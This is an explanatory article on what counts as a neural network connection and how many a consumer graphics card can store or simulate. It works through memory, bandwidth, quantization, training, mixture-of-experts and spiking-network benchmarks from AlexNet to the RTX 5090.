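# Moore's law and the number of neural network connections a graphics card can simulate

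## What a simulated connection is

A neural network is a set of simple units that pass signals to one another over connections. In a brain, the units are nerve cells (neurons). Artificial neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and image recognition, are software. Most large ones run on graphics cards, which are circuit boards with their own processor and memory that manufacturers first designed to draw video games. A consumer card is one sold for gaming PCs, such as those in Nvidia's GeForce line, rather than the more expensive accelerators used in data centres.

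In 2008 one consumer graphics card could hold a few hundred million connections, and today one can hold tens of billions. People often compare that growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some also argue that a machine with as many connections as a brain would be about as intelligent. Both comparisons depend on what counts as a connection, and engineers have used the word for several different things.

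### From synapse to multiply-and-add

A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. When the first neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse runs down its output fibre to the synapse, which usually releases a chemical that makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Roughly, the second neuron adds up the effects of all its incoming synapses and fires when the total passes a threshold.

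Artificial networks keep the adding of inputs and the adjustable connection strengths of biological neurons, and drop most of the rest. Each connection has a weight, a stored number that sets its strength. Suppose a unit has three incoming connections with weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and the units sending signals along them output 4, 1 and 0.5. The computer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the products to get 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. It then applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero, and the result is the unit's output.

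Simulating a connection takes one multiplication and one addition. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021), a comparison of chip designs, treats this "multiply-and-accumulate" step as the essential operation of neural network hardware. The step multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Three decades earlier, in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, a review of nine early neural network chips, Holler had defined an artificial synapse similarly, as something that stores one weight and calculates one product whenever a new input arrives. Holler called that calculation a "connection", which is one source of later confusion, since the word also means the link itself.

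Spiking networks are closer to biology. Their neurons send brief pulses, and the program tracks each neuron's state over time. In the simplest versions, a pulse is either present or absent, so the program can simulate a synapse without multiplication. When a pulse arrives, it adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's input. More detailed versions give each synapse its own delay or learning rule, which requires more memory and arithmetic.

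### Why graphics cards suit the work

Drawing a game means doing nearly the same calculation for millions of pixels, many times a second. Graphics processors therefore have thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same operation on different data. A neural network layer also repeats the same operation on different data. According to *CSM-NN* (2020), a paper on simulating electronic circuits with neural networks, a layer with D inputs and H units requires H separate sums of D products each. No sum depends on another, so they can all run at once. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units requires a million multiplications. The Nvidia processor that the paper describes has 3,584 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, so under ideal conditions it could finish them in about 280 rounds.

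Engineers noticed that neural networks suit parallel hardware long before gaming cards could take advantage of this. In the 1980s, Brown's *Neural Network Implementation Approaches for the Connection Machine* described how to put networks on a SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") parallel computer. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, did it on an experimental IBM machine whose 566 processors all received the same instruction at once.

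Witbrock and Zagha considered two ways of dividing the work. The first was to spread the network itself over the processors, which works on a SIMD machine because all weights need the same treatment, but the processors must exchange a great deal of data. They chose the second, which was to give every processor a full copy of the network and a different share of the training examples. Software for graphics cards now commonly combines the two, spreading both a layer's sums and a batch of examples over the cores.

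Newer cards also have tensor cores, circuits that perform a block of multiply-and-add operations in one instruction. Graphics cards are less suited to irregular work. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists sparse networks, in which most of the possible connections are missing, among the cases that complicate hardware design.

### Connections and weights are different counts

In a fully connected layer, every input connects to every unit, and each connection has its own weight. A layer with a hundred inputs and fifty units therefore has 5,000 connections and 5,000 weights. In some other networks, the number of connections differs from the number of weights.

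Many networks use weight sharing, in which one stored weight sets the strength of many connections. The standard example comes from Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, who introduced AlexNet, an image-recognition network that they trained on two gaming cards. Its first layer consists of 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the program slides across the picture, computing a weighted sum at each stop. The course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* work through the numbers:

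- Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in 3 colours, so it has 363 weights. Ninety-six filters have 34,848.
- The picture is 227 pixels wide and the filter moves 4 pixels at a time, which gives (227 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down, or 3,025 in all.
- Every filter has one unit at every position. That makes 290,400 units with 363 incoming connections each, or 105,415,200 connections.

The program applies each filter at 3,025 positions, so the layer has 3,025 times as many connections as weights. These counts leave out the 96 biases, which are constants that the program adds to the sums. Sharing filters makes sense because a pattern worth detecting in one corner of a picture, such as a horizontal edge, is probably worth detecting elsewhere too. Stanford CS231n's notes give centred photographs of faces as an exception, because eyes and hair appear in predictable places and call for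 different filters.

Sources disagree on the connection count even for this much-studied layer. The 2012 paper gives the picture width as 224 pixels, for which the formula yields 54.25 positions, which is impossible. A guess in the Stanford notes is that Krizhevsky padded the images with three extra pixels and did not mention it. Lecture slides by Kainz, in *Deep Learning*, give the layer 101 million operations, which matches 54 × 54 positions. The two connection counts differ by about 4 percent, but the number of weights is the same.

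The gap is smaller for whole networks because their fully connected layers lower the average. The table shows the AlexNet layer alongside figures for all of AlexNet and for LeNet, a 1998 network that read handwritten digits. The whole-network figures come from Grosse's *Lecture 12*, a set of University of Toronto course notes.

| Network or layer | Connections | Weights | Connections per weight |
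|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, first filter layer | 117,600 | 150 | 784 |
| LeNet, first fully connected layer | 48,000 | 48,000 | 1 |
| AlexNet, first layer | 105,415,200 | 34,848 | 3,025 |
| AlexNet, whole network | 652 million | 60 million | about 11 |

The figure of 60 million counts parameters, meaning weights plus the far less numerous biases. Grosse points out that weights take up memory, while connections require arithmetic. A card's capacity, in the sense of how many it can hold, is therefore a count of weights, as is the figure of tens of billions for today's cards. Biological synapses each have their own physical strength, so a brain has no obvious equivalent of a filter that is reused in 3,025 places. A comparison between AlexNet and a brain can therefore differ by a factor of eleven depending on whether it uses AlexNet's weights or its connections.

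### Stored, updated per second, or trained

A reported number of connections can also be a speed. For example, a Mitsubishi research chip described in Holler's review stored 28,000 synapses but could compute 5.6 billion connections per second (CPS), using each weight about 200,000 times a second. While learning, it could make 1.4 billion connection updates per second (CUPS), where an update means calculating and storing a new value for a weight.

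Holler assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second, and so estimated that a biological synapse handles about 100 pulses a second. Holler also estimated that an ordinary computer of the day performed about one operation per second for each word of its memory. The special chips were extremely fast and extremely small next to either, and Holler compared them to slugs "crawling at the speed of sound".

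Witbrock and Zagha used NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds, as their test. It has 203 inputs, 60 units in the middle and 26 outputs, plus a constant input that feeds both the middle units and the outputs. This gives 204 × 60 + 61 × 26 = 13,826 connections, each with its own weight. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, the weights fill about 55 kilobytes, regardless of the machine's speed.

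Witbrock and Zagha calculated the rate by multiplying the number of connections by the number of patterns the program had processed, then dividing by the time. One pass through their 12,022 training patterns requires 166 million connection calculations. With 356 of the IBM machine's processors working, they reached 901 million connections per second, so a pass took under a fifth of a second. In the same comparison, a Cray-2 supercomputer reached 7 million connections per second.

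They also warned that the definition of the unit "is not standard". They counted a complete learning step, which took an average of 4.23 arithmetic operations, as one connection, while in Holler's CPS one connection was a single multiply-and-add.

Brain simulation has a related measure, synaptic updates per second (SUPS). An "update" here usually means passing a signal through a synapse, whether or not the synapse's strength changes, though some writers treat SUPS as a new name for CUPS. The count depends heavily on how the program runs. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons with 100 synapses each, or 100,000 synapses in total, and every neuron fires 10 times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives makes 1 million updates per simulated second, while one that updates every synapse each millisecond makes 100 million for the same network.

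Rates of this kind remain in use because they make running times easy to predict. Pinti and Grossetie (1995), in *Comparing The Performance Of Fifteen Processors Using The CPS Unit*, recommended CPS because a processor's performance can be estimated from its rating and the number of connections. The benchmark in *Sparse Deep Neural Network Graph Challenge* (2019) still multiplies inputs by connections and divides by seconds. The rate is a poor guide to a network's size, however. In the benchmark's reference timings, a network with 3.9 million connections ran at 376 million per second and took about ten minutes, while one with 1 billion connections, 256 times as many, ran at 336 million per second and took about 50 hours.

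To run a network, the computer goes through it once from input to output. To train it, the computer also compares the output with the desired answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. Grosse estimates that running takes about one multiply-and-add per connection and the backward pass about two more. AlexNet, with 652 million connections, therefore needs about 0.65 billion multiply-and-adds to classify one picture and about 2 billion to train on it.

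Training also needs more memory than running. Witbrock and Zagha's program stored each weight along with its pending change and its previous change, so NETtalk needed 41,478 stored numbers for training, against 13,826 for running. Training also has to keep the units' outputs until the backward pass has used them.

A network can also mix trained and fixed connections. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a forerunner of LeNet in which training set every connection. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the first few layers used constants chosen by hand, which were part of every calculation but which training did not change.

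### What Moore's law covers

Gordon Moore made his observation about the cost of chip components while he was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, before he co-founded Intel. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. His trend line was based on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

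Ten years later Moore reviewed the forecast, found that the industry had kept up with it, and lowered the rate to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year". In the full sentence, which WikiChip reproduces, he said only that the new slope "might approximate" that rate by the end of the decade. People now call this 1975 version Moore's law. The popular figure of 18 months comes from another Intel executive, David House, who was referring to chip performance.

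Moore originally counted resistors and diodes as well as transistors, but the modern version of his law covers only transistors. It doesn't predict how fast a chip calculates, how much memory is beside it on a graphics card, or how quickly data moves between the two. More transistors help with all three, but each can increase at a different rate.

To compare such paces one needs a common measure, and the usual one is the doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor r over t years, its doubling time is

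t / log₂(r)

where log₂(r) is the number of doublings in r. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, noted that under the annual law complexity should have risen about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975. A factor of 65,000 is almost exactly 16 doublings, and 16 years divided by 16 doublings is one year. Over the same period a doubling time of 18 months would have given growth of about 1,600-fold, and a doubling time of two years only 256-fold.

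## What limits the number of connections on one card

To run a network, a graphics card stores the weights, moves them from its memory to its processor, and uses them in multiplications and additions. Memory size determines whether the network fits. Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the card can move between memory and processor, determine how fast the network runs. Precision, the number of bits used to store each weight, affects all three limits.

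The worked example here is the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card since its launch in early 2025. A successor may not arrive until 2028, according to leakers cited in TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026). Nvidia lists the RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s and a peak speed of 1,676 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

### Memory size

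The largest number of weights that fit on a card is

(memory in bytes − working memory) / bytes per weight

With no working memory at all, the RTX 5090 would hold these numbers of weights:

| Precision | Bytes per weight | Most weights in 32 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4 | 8 billion |
| 16-bit | 2 | 16 billion |
| 8-bit | 1 | 32 billion |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 64 billion |
| 2-bit | 0.25 | 128 billion |

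Real networks fall short of these ceilings, partly because "4-bit" files also contain scaling factors and usually keep some weights at higher precision, so they take up more than 4 bits per weight. The AI bench's *What the community has measured* (2026), a compilation of users' test results, lists a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits that takes 39.6 GB across two cards, or about 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, 32 GB would hold about 57 billion weights.

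Working memory takes the rest. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program stores some intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far (the "KV cache") to avoid recomputing them. The AI bench lists a 30-billion-weight model that takes 17.3 GB with room for 4,000 tokens and about 31 GB with 147,000 tokens loaded. The two tests used different cards and slightly different 4-bit formats, but nearly all of the extra 14 GB is cache, at roughly 95 kilobytes per token. At 4 bits each, 28 billion more weights could fit in that 14 GB.

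The cache can also use lower precision. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports tests on three current gaming cards, in which storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 made contexts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens possible on 16 GB cards. Some brain simulations save memory by regenerating connections from a rule whenever they need them instead of storing them.

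### Memory bandwidth

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the network. The RTX 5090's processor has 96 MB of shared cache on the chip, which is far too little for billions of weights. The weights therefore have to come from the card's main memory again for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chips, derives the resulting ceiling for a single stream of text:

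tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights read per token

Active weights are the ones the network uses for that token. A dense network uses all its weights for every token. At 4 bits each, 32 billion weights take up 16 GB, so the RTX 5090, which reads 1,792 GB a second, can generate at most 1,792 / 16 = 112 tokens a second with a dense network of that size. At 8 bits each, the weights would fill the card's 32 GB, leaving no room for working memory, and the limit would be 56 tokens a second. That limit applies to any dense network that fills the card, whatever its precision, because the card takes 1/56 of a second to read its whole memory once.

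Measured speeds are lower than the ceiling. The AI bench lists 61 tokens a second for Qwen3 32B, a dense model, at 4 bits on an RTX 5090. That test used 18.6 GB of memory, which gives a ceiling of 96 tokens a second, so the model ran at a little under two thirds of the ceiling. In *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, Hessling got 52 tokens a second from a dense 27-billion-weight model at about 5 bits. That model used 20 GB and ran at 58 percent of the ceiling for that amount of memory.

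Better software gets closer to the card's peak bandwidth. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) compared three programs on the same kind of card with 16-bit weights, and they reached 73 to 75 percent of the peak. The formula is less reliable for cards with faster memory. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights on data-centre cards and found that the L4 reached 81 percent of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27 percent. The paper attributes the H100's gap to the computer's main processor, which has to launch each small step of the calculation. The faster the card finishes a step, the larger the share of time taken up by the launch delay.

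Software can also produce more than one token each time the card reads the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that on H100 cards this could halve the time per token for a 70-billion-weight model when an 8-billion-weight model makes the predictions. Hessling had hoped to reach 85 to 120 tokens a second on the RTX 5090 with this technique, but every version he tried hit a software problem, so he got the 52 tokens a second without it.

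### Arithmetic

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) counts a multiply-and-add as two operations, so a token takes about two operations per active weight. A dense 32-billion-weight model therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token. At its 4-bit peak, the RTX 5090 has enough arithmetic capacity for about 26,000 tokens a second, more than 200 times what its bandwidth allows for one stream. For 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia lists 209.5 trillion operations per second, enough for about 3,300 tokens a second. At the measured 61 tokens a second, the card does about 4 trillion operations per second and leaves nearly all of its arithmetic units idle.

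The card does many more calculations per second when the model reads a prompt than when it writes. All of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to many tokens. In the AI bench's figures, Qwen3 32B reads a prompt at 2,931 tokens a second on the RTX 5090, 48 times as fast as it writes. Reading at that speed takes about 188 trillion operations per second.

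Batching has the same effect, because the card serves many users at once and each reading of the weights produces one token for every user. Knoop and Holtmann ran Qwen3-8B, which has 8.2 billion weights, at 4 bits on an RTX 5090. The bandwidth formula limits a single stream to about 440 tokens a second. With 64 short requests at once, the card produced 4,678 tokens a second in total, or about 73 per user, and its peak was 6,894. Longer texts reduce the benefit, because every user needs a separate cache and the card spends more time reading prompts. With eight users, the total was 411 tokens a second for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 232 for prompts of 16,000.

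### Cannell's formula

Jacob Cannell, who founded the GPU rental company Vast.ai, tried to put speed, size and batching into one formula in 2015. He had argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that *A Decade Later* (2025) dates to 24 June of that year, that the brain is a general-purpose learning system. He had also written that a single graphics card could train and run a network of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion compressed or shared synapses. When a reader used that figure to work out how many cards would equal a brain, Cannell called it a gross oversimplification and offered a more realistic model:

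B × FLOP/s = M × F × N

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the card's arithmetic speed. N is the number of connections in the network, F is how many times a second the program updates the network, and M is how many copies run at once. The right-hand side is therefore the number of connection updates per second. B is the software's efficiency, measured as the number of connection updates per operation.

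Cannell's example was a card that performs a trillion operations per second. It could run 100 copies of a billion-connection network, updating each copy 10 times a second. That makes 100 × 10 × 1 billion = 1 trillion connection updates per second, or one per operation, so B is 1. A single copy would update only about 50 times a second, which makes about 50 billion connection updates per second, so B falls to about 0.05.

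He attributed the difference to memory and bandwidth, and the bandwidth formula shows how that could happen. A billion 32-bit weights take up 4 GB. Running one copy of the network at 50 Hz means reading them 50 times a second, which requires 200 GB/s. A hundred copies running at 10 Hz can share each reading, so they need only 40 GB/s while doing 20 times as much arithmetic.

B therefore depends on the number of copies as well as on the quality of the software. For a single stream of Qwen3 32B on the RTX 5090, B is about 0.001 relative to the card's 4-bit peak. A value of 1 is also optimistic, because multiplication and addition are usually counted as two operations, so a program that performs both for every connection cannot exceed 0.5. Cannell expected B to keep rising, roughly doubling every year, which would require programs to skip or share many of these operations.

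The formula has no term for memory size. If each of the 10 billion synapses in Cannell's earlier figure had its own 32-bit weight, the weights would fill 40 GB, more memory than even an RTX 5090 has. The figure was possible only because many connections shared a weight, as they do in AlexNet.

### Lower precision

Quantization stores a network's weights at lower precision. A simple 4-bit version works on small groups of weights. Suppose a group contains 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. The program picks a scale for the group, here 0.1, divides each weight by it and rounds to a whole number, which gives 1, −7, 3 and 0. Each of these numbers fits in 4 bits, and the program stores one scale for the whole group. To use the weights, the program multiplies the stored numbers by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.

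The rounding errors are small here because the weights are similar in size. If one weight were 7, the scale would have to be about 1, and 0.12, 0.33 and 0.04 would all round to zero. Most work on quantization methods deals with such outliers. AWQ, a widely used method, rescales the weights that matter most before rounding, and SpinQuant multiplies the weights by rotation matrices that spread the large values out.

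Knoop and Holtmann compared 16-bit models with two 4-bit versions. One, AWQ, stores only the weights at 4 bits and calculates at 16 bits. The other, Nvidia's NVFP4 format, also rounds the signals that pass between units to 4 bits, so it can use the fast 4-bit circuits in the newest cards. The tests covered general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and common sense (HellaSwag).

| Model and test | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and signals |
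|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 77.3% | not tested | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.0% | not tested | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | 74.9% | not tested | 72.9% |
| Gemma3-12B, MMLU | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma3-12B, GSM8K | 82.5% | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| Gemma3-12B, HellaSwag | 40.1% | 39.4% | 38.0% |

The losses are about 2 points for Qwen3-8B and 2 to 4 points for Gemma3-12B in the faster format. GSM8K has only 1,319 problems, too few to measure a 2-point difference reliably, but the scores fell on every test. With eight users, Qwen3-8B's output rose from 260 to 411 tokens a second, compared with 314 when only the weights were 4-bit. Total memory use fell by about half rather than three quarters.

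For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at lower precision seems to be better than a smaller one at higher precision. Gemma3-27B needs about 54 GB at 16 bits, too much for the card. With 4-bit weights it needs about 14 GB, less than the 24 GB that Gemma3-12B needs at 16 bits, and it scored higher than the smaller model on all three tests, with 69.1 percent on MMLU and 88.9 percent on GSM8K. Knoop and Holtmann warn against comparing different models in their results, since the models differ in more than size, but these two at least belong to the same family.

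A weight stored in fewer than 4 bits can take very few values, and a 2-bit weight can take only four. Apple's model for the iPhone, which has about 3 billion weights, uses a version of this idea called palettization, in which each weight is a short code that points to an entry in a small table of values. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes 4 bits as the practical standard and lists accuracy under more extreme quantization, especially for the hardest models, as an open problem. So although the RTX 5090 can store 128 billion weights at 2 bits each, a network stored that way might not work well.

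### Training

In the usual recipe for training language models, every weight takes up about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight that the calculations use
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which measures how a change in the weight would affect the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy, so that very small changes do not vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which set the size of each change

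The RTX 5090 can therefore train at most 32 GB / 16 bytes = 2 billion weights in full, although it can hold 64 billion 4-bit weights when only running a network. The real number is lower because the units' outputs also take up memory.

Training time is also a limit. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, and a common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per weight, or 40 billion tokens for 2 billion weights. That would take 26 days at the card's full 16-bit speed, and longer in practice because real programs do not reach full speed.

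QLoRA, a 2023 method, reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning (adapting an already trained network). It stores the existing weights at 4 bits each and trains only small adapters, which it adds beside each large layer. An adapter reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, expands them again and adds the result to the layer's output.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. An adapter that reduces the input to 16 numbers has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8 percent of the layer's total. For a 32-billion-weight model, the fixed weights take up 16 GB and the adapters, at 16 bytes per weight, take up about 4 GB. That leaves 12 of an RTX 5090's 32 GB for the units' outputs and other working memory. Training all the weights would need 512 GB.

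The program has to convert the 4-bit weights to 16 bits each time it uses them, which slows training. The adapters also allow only a limited kind of change to each layer, so the method suits adapting a model to a task better than training one from scratch. Once trained, adapters need few extra resources. Knoop and Holtmann served three at once on a single copy of Qwen3-8B, for customer support, technical writing and structured data, and concluded that switching between them added little overhead. This result is rough because they inferred it from runs with different text lengths.

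### Keeping weights in main memory

If a network is too large for the card's memory, some of its weights can stay in the computer's main memory. The simplest way to use them is to copy them to the card over the PCI Express link whenever the calculation needs them. *MELINOE* (2026), a paper on running large models in limited memory, gives this link's speed as 64 GB/s for the generation that the RTX 5090 uses and 32 GB/s for the one before. The RTX 5090's own memory is 28 times as fast as the newer link.

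A dense model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits fills 35 GB. If 28 GB of it is on the RTX 5090 and the other 7 GB is in main memory, the card needs about 16 milliseconds per token to read its own share and 109 milliseconds, seven eighths of the total, to receive the remaining fifth of the weights. This limits the card to 8 tokens a second, compared with 51 if the whole model were on the card.

The method is slower than using a larger card but gives the same output. Some programs have the main processor do the arithmetic for the weights in main memory, so that only the units' outputs cross the link. The speed of that part then depends on the bandwidth of main memory, which in a desktop PC is also far lower than that of the card's memory.

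### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token. Many of its layers contain several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. All the experts' weights have to be in memory, but the program reads and multiplies only those of the chosen experts. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token.

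At 4 bits, 3 billion active weights take up 1.5 GB, which limits the RTX 5090 to about 1,200 tokens a second. The AI bench lists 194 for this model, and *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) reports 214. That is over three times the speed of the dense 32-billion-weight model, although the dense model has about 11 times as many active weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar ratio on an H100 at 8 bits: 155 tokens a second for a 30-billion-weight mixture of experts and 46 for a dense 32-billion-weight model. Launch delays and reading the cache probably explain much of the shortfall, since neither shrinks with the number of active weights.

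A mixture of experts loses most of its speed advantage on long texts, because the card has to read the cache as well as the active weights for every token. The model with 147,000 tokens loaded has 3 billion active weights and ran at 52 tokens a second. Its cache takes up about 14 GB, nine times the size of its active weights.

Batching also helps a mixture of experts less than a dense model, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the card may have to read most of them. The idle experts also take up memory that could hold more users' caches. *The qs Inequality* (2026) compared a mixture of experts with a dense model on 64 data-centre cards. With long texts, the mixture of experts needed six times as much memory traffic per token, and the dense model was faster. These drawbacks matter much more to companies that serve many users than to one person with a gaming card.

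For that person, a mixture of experts also makes main memory far more useful. Even if all 3 billion active weights had to cross the 64 GB/s link for every token, the model could generate up to 43 tokens a second, against 4 for a dense 32-billion-weight model. AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* cites a user's report of running the 35-billion-weight model at 44 tokens a second on an RTX 5060 Ti, a 16 GB card too small to hold it, with some of the experts on the main processor. *MELINOE* tested a related arrangement that keeps a few experts from each layer on the card. One test machine had a 24 GB RTX 4090 and 270 GB of main memory. At 4 bits per weight, the card could store 48 billion weights and the main memory another 540 billion.

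## Brain-like spiking networks on gaming cards

Spiking networks, unlike language models, run through simulated time in small steps. Neuroscientists use these networks to study the activity of brain circuits, so many of the networks have thousands of synapses per neuron, as in the brain. Neuroscientists measure a simulation's speed by how many seconds the computer takes to simulate one second of biological time. A simulation that takes one second runs in real time.

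### What happens in a time step

A typical time step is 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of biological time takes 10,000 steps. In each step, the program updates every neuron and then delivers pulses to the targets of the neurons that fired.

One of the simplest neuron models, leaky integrate-and-fire, describes a neuron by its voltage V:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I

E is the resting voltage, I is the current arriving through the synapses, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. Suppose a neuron rests at −65 millivolts, is now at −60 and has a τ of 10 milliseconds. Without input, its voltage moves about 1 percent of the way back to rest in one step, to −60.05 millivolts. Incoming pulses push the voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, such as −50 millivolts, the neuron fires and the program resets the voltage. Each neuron's update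 depends only on its own state and input, so the card can update thousands of neurons at once.

Delivering the pulses is harder, partly because they take different times to arrive. In *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2020) describe how their program NeuronGPU does it. The program sorts each neuron's outgoing connections into groups with the same delay. When the neuron fires, the pulse goes into a queue, and the program counts how many steps it has been there. When the count matches a group's delay, the card starts a separate thread (a small parallel task) for every connection in that group. Each thread adds its connection's weight to the target neuron's input.

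### Why scattered connections slow the card down

A dense layer's weights can be stored in a table, where each weight's position shows which two units it connects. Most possible connections in a brain circuit are missing, so a full table would be mostly zeros. The alternative is a list that stores each weight with its target neuron's number. Balaji, Yavuz and Nowotny (2014), in *Scalability and Optimization Strategies for GPU Enhanced Neural Networks (GeNN)*, compare the two for GeNN, a simulator from the University of Sussex. The table needs one number for every possible pair of neurons, while the list needs two per connection, plus one per neuron to mark where its part of the list starts.

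The standard test network in this field is a 2014 model by Potjans and Diesmann of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections, which is 5 percent of the 5.9 billion possible pairs. A table of every possible pair would need 5.9 billion numbers. A list of only the actual connections would need about 600 million, a tenth as many, although it uses two numbers per connection where a dense layer uses one per weight.

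The list also makes memory access irregular, because a spiking neuron's targets are scattered in memory. A card moves at least 32 bytes at a time, and adding a weight to one target's input usually changes only 4 of them. In a dense layer, neighbouring threads read neighbouring weights, so one transfer supplies many threads. If several pulses reach the same spiking neuron in the same step, the additions also have to happen one at a time.

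Each step involves surprisingly little work. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), which compares simulators on the Potjans-Diesmann network, reports about 2.47 million pulses and 9.6 billion deliveries to synapses in ten biological seconds. That is an average of 25 firing neurons and 96,000 deliveries per step. The card has to finish one step before it can start the next, and each step has fixed costs. GeNN launches four small programs on the card per step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The launches therefore take about 10 microseconds for every 100 microseconds of biological time, which would limit the simulation to about ten times real time even if everything else were instant.

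### Networks with stored connections

The table lists results on single cards.

| Year | Card | Neurons | Connections | Seconds per biological second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | GTX 280 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1.5 |
| 2020 | RTX 2080 Ti | 77,000 | 300 million | 1.06 |
| 2020 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1 million | 1 billion | about 70 |
| 2021 | Titan RTX | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.7 |
| 2021 | Titan RTX | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion, regenerated | 462 |
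| 2023 | RTX 4090 | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.27 |

The GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 1 GB of memory. In *A configurable simulation environment for the efficient simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks*, Nageswaran, Dutt and colleagues (2009) also used it to simulate a network of 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which is larger than the one in the table. The simulation ran up to 26 times as fast as their version for an ordinary processor. A gigabyte could hold 250 million 32-bit weights if it stored nothing else, but their simulator also modelled delays and learning, which need additional memory.

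Eleven years later, Golosio and colleagues used NeuronGPU to run the Potjans-Diesmann network on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card with 11 GB of memory. Each second of biological time took 1.055 seconds to simulate. The standard simulator, NEST, took 62.7 seconds on the same PC's eight-core processor. They compared how often neurons fired, how irregular the firing was and how closely pairs of neurons fired together. The results from NeuronGPU and NEST differed no more than those from two NEST runs with different random numbers.

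The million-neuron network had only about three times as many connections as the Potjans-Diesmann network but took 66 times as long to simulate. Its neurons also fired more often, about 31 times a second compared with roughly 3, so the simulation had about 32 times as many pulses to deliver. It also used a more detailed neuron model, with two equations per neuron.

NeuronGPU later became NEST GPU, the graphics-card version of NEST. *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (Golosio, Villamar and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of NEST GPU and GeNN on four cards. The RTX 4090 took 0.386 seconds to simulate one second of biological time with NEST GPU and 0.272 with GeNN, although the two programs supplied the network's outside input differently. With either program, the gaming card was faster than the A100, a data-centre card with more memory. Golosio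 and colleagues attribute NEST GPU's result to the RTX 4090's high clock speed. That would make sense, because a network this small leaves much of a large card unused but still has to go through 10,000 steps in order.

They also shortened the network's set-up time. Earlier versions created the connections in the computer's main memory and copied them to the card, which took 48 seconds on the RTX 4090 machine. Creating them on the card takes about half a second. GeNN is equally quick, except that whenever the network's design changes, it must first generate and compile a new program, which adds about 8 seconds.

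At its best speed, the RTX 4090 makes about 3.5 billion deliveries a second. The newer RTX 5090 uses about 2 trillion weights a second, more than 500 times as many, when generating text with the dense 32-billion-weight model described earlier. Scattered memory access explains only part of the gap. At the RTX 4090's best speed, each step lasts 27 microseconds, and launch delays alone could take up more than a third of that time.

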